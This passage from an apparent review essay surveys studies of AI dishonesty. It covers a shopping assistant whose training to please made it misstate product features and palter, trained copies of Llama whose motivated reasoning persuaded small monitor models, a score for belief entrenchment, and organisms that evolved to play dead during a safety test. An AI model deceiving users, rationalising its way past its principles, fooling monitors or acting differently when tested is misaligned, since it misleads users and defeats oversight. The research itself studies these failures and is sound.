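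After training, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than much more confused about it. The index misses some ways of misleading people, including *paltering*, which uses true statements to give a false impression. Paltering also became more common after training, and shoppers' losses from it nearly doubled.

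### Reasoning towards a trained answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning is a report, like the colleague's explanation of a date, and someone can report their reasoning accurately even if a wish distorted it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, therefore distinguish two properties that a model's reasoning can have at the same time. It is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and *motivated* if it works towards a conclusion fixed in advance.

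Howe and Carroll trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer certain answers. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests. Two others learned to recommend either the safer or the riskier of two options, and another two learned to recommend either an immediate reward or a larger one later. They then gave each copy a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite of what it had learned.

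As training went on, all five copies followed their constitutions less often and gave more reasons why their answers complied. One copy argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so helping the fight against racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the ratings rose during training. Its rating was within one point of a human rating in 46 of 50 sampled cases.

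The copies trained on opposite preferences are the most informative. Both began as the same model and were given the same kind of question, but one argued for the safe option and the other for the risky one, each against its instructions. They differed in which conclusion their trained preferences favored. The original model's training text can't explain their disagreement, since both copies shared it.

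The prompt may have made the effect stronger. For the choices about risk and timing, Howe and Carroll told the model to state the answer it thought correct before working through its principles. Yudkowsky's clever arguer also starts with a conclusion and then argues for it. When they told the model just to follow the constitution, it complied more often, but in most settings it still complied less as training went on. Because the prompt stayed the same throughout training, it can't explain that change. The evidence comes from one small model, and Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once.

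They also asked an untrained copy of Llama to judge whether the answers followed the constitution. In a growing number of cases, it spotted a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasons for it. Gemini made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. Howe and Carroll note that companies often use small models as monitors because they are cheap and fast. They suggest looking at a model's internal activity as well as its words, and *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tries this by searching for signs of motivated reasoning before and after a model writes out its reasoning.

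### Can the starting view predict the change?

An accurate reasoner's expected credence after thinking should equal their credence before. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this rule into a test that works even when nobody knows the right answer. They took a model's credence near the start of its reasoning, *b*, and the later change in it, Δ*b*, across many questions, and fitted the line

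Δ*b* = *Mb* + *c*.

The slope *M*, called the Martingale Score, should be about zero for a reasoner who follows the rule. If it is positive, the model tends to move further towards whatever it already favoured. With a slope of 0.1, for example, a claim that starts at 0.8 rises on average by 0.05 more, or falls by 0.05 less, than one that starts at 0.3.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models forecast events, considered contested opinions from an online forum, and decided whether a conference should accept scientific papers. GPT-4o read their reasoning and estimated the confidence expressed at each step. When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think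 critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 scores was clearly different from zero.

Random mistakes in reading the starting credence can't explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o happens to read a starting credence as higher than it is, the next reading will probably be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. A more serious alternative is that models first understate their confidence and then correct it. That correction should make their answers more accurate, but in forecasting, higher scores went with less accurate predictions.

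The score doesn't show why a model is stubborn, since someone can hold on to a first impression without gaining anything from it. The score can also miss a simple motive. For example, a chatbot might always raise its credence in whatever the user hopes for by 0.1, whether it started at 0.3 or 0.8. It would break the rule every time, but the slope would be zero because the constant *c* would absorb the whole bias. To detect the bias, an investigator would have to look at *c* and code the answers by what the user wanted.

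### When the measures disagree

The measures detect different faults, so one system can pass some of them and fail others.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' lie rate | Answers under pressure and neutral answers | A falsehood that the model also gives when asked neutrally |
| Liang and colleagues' index | A model's claims and its own estimates | Bias in the estimates, and misleading truths |
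| Howe and Carroll's ratings | Reasoning at different stages of training towards a goal | Motivated reasoning that the judge finds convincing |
| He and colleagues' score | Starting credences and later changes | A constant lean towards one answer |

The lie rate is closest to the narrow sense of lying, and the index is closest to Frankfurt's idea of bullshit. The Martingale Score measures how badly a model responds to reasons, whatever the cause. The best evidence under the functional criterion comes from the two studies that changed what a model's training rewarded and found that its statements changed accordingly.

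Ren and colleagues' rule and the functional criterion can give very different verdicts on the shopping assistant. When the retrained model had no information about 5G, it still claimed 84.5 per cent of the time that the product had it. If neutral questions showed that the model had no consistent belief about this, none of those claims would count as lies under Ren and colleagues' rule. Under the functional criterion they are dishonest, because a reward for pleasing shoppers explains them.

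Suppose a developer kept training the assistant until it answered "yes, it has 5G" even to a neutral question with nobody to please. Its lie rate would fall because its statements would match its elicited beliefs, and its Bullshit Index might fall too. The assistant would then be like the colleague, who gives the same convenient date in private. A company could improve a model's score on such a test either by making its statements honest or by making its "beliefs" convenient, and the score alone would not show which had happened.

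An AI system that, like the doctor, lied to a patient to leave the patient with a more accurate estimate would also get different results from the two tests, failing a test for lying but passing the functional criterion.

### Are these really beliefs and goals?

A model may answer the same question differently when someone rephrases it, so it is doubtful that either answer reveals a belief. Researchers also disagree about how to measure a model's beliefs. Liang and colleagues use the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers, while He and colleagues think that both these probabilities and a model's own statements of confidence are unreliable. They study only the confidence that a model's text expresses, and take no position on whether the model believes anything.

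Ren and colleagues reply by asking the model each question several times and discarding inconsistent answers. This is sensible, though a model could give the same answer five times and a different one the sixth time. They also describe evidence that models use the same fact in different tasks. A model that names Paris as the capital of France will also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. This evidence resembles the test of whether the colleague books a train for Saturday, because both concern what else depends on the supposed belief.

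Researchers can often apply the functional criterion without eliciting a belief. In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues gave the assistant the facts, so they could compare its claims with what it had received. After training, the association between claims and facts fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 0 means no association. Someone who doubts that the assistant believes anything can still accept that its claims came to depend less on its information and more on what shoppers wanted to hear.

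Another objection is that a biased answer may come from the text a model learned from and not from any goal. People wrote that text, and people are often stubborn and like to please, which may be why He and colleagues' models held on to their first impressions. The objection is much weaker against the experiments that changed the reward, because the shopping assistant had learned from the same text before and after its extra training, and Howe and Carroll's copies also shared the text they learned from. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison for a finished product whose training is secret, so they should be slower to say that a goal explains its errors.

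Critics also worry that words such as "deceive" wrongly suggest that AI systems have minds. Park and colleagues answer partly by appealing to functionalism, under which a machine could probably have beliefs and goals without being conscious. They accept that other theories are more demanding, some requiring inner representations with particular features. But they argue that the danger doesn't depend on which view is right. For example, Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe language models as playing roles rather than believing what they say. Park and colleagues reply that, on this view, we should ask when a model adopts a deceptive role. Even someone who thinks a model only predicts words can ask whether those words regularly cause false beliefs.

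These replies justify studying the behaviour, but not every word researchers use for it. Liang and colleagues write of an AI system's "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it prioritises. Davis similarly cautions the reader with the word "algorithmic". We could test for something more like an aim by blocking the assistant's usual way of pleasing people and seeing whether it finds another, as the father did when his son stopped reacting to shouting. The four studies of language models did not run this test. They provide good evidence that rewards can select for misleading statements, but much weaker evidence that a model is pursuing a plan.

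AI systems are easier to judge than people in one respect. An investigator can start 2,000 conversations with the chatbot from the same point, give it the same facts about the job, and change only who seems to be asking. Nobody can return the colleague to the moment before the fifth promise and have a different person ask for the date. Suppose the chatbot promises Friday in 800 of the 1,000 conversations with the client, but in only 300 of the 1,000 with a scheduler who has no preference. About 500 of the 800 promises are then due to the client being the one who asks. This shows how strongly the client's presence affects this chatbot in this situation. No group experiment could show the same about the colleague.

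The comparison works only if the chatbot treats the test like a real request. Park and colleagues describe a safety test designed to remove simulated organisms that copied themselves too fast. The organisms evolved to play dead during the test and so survived it.
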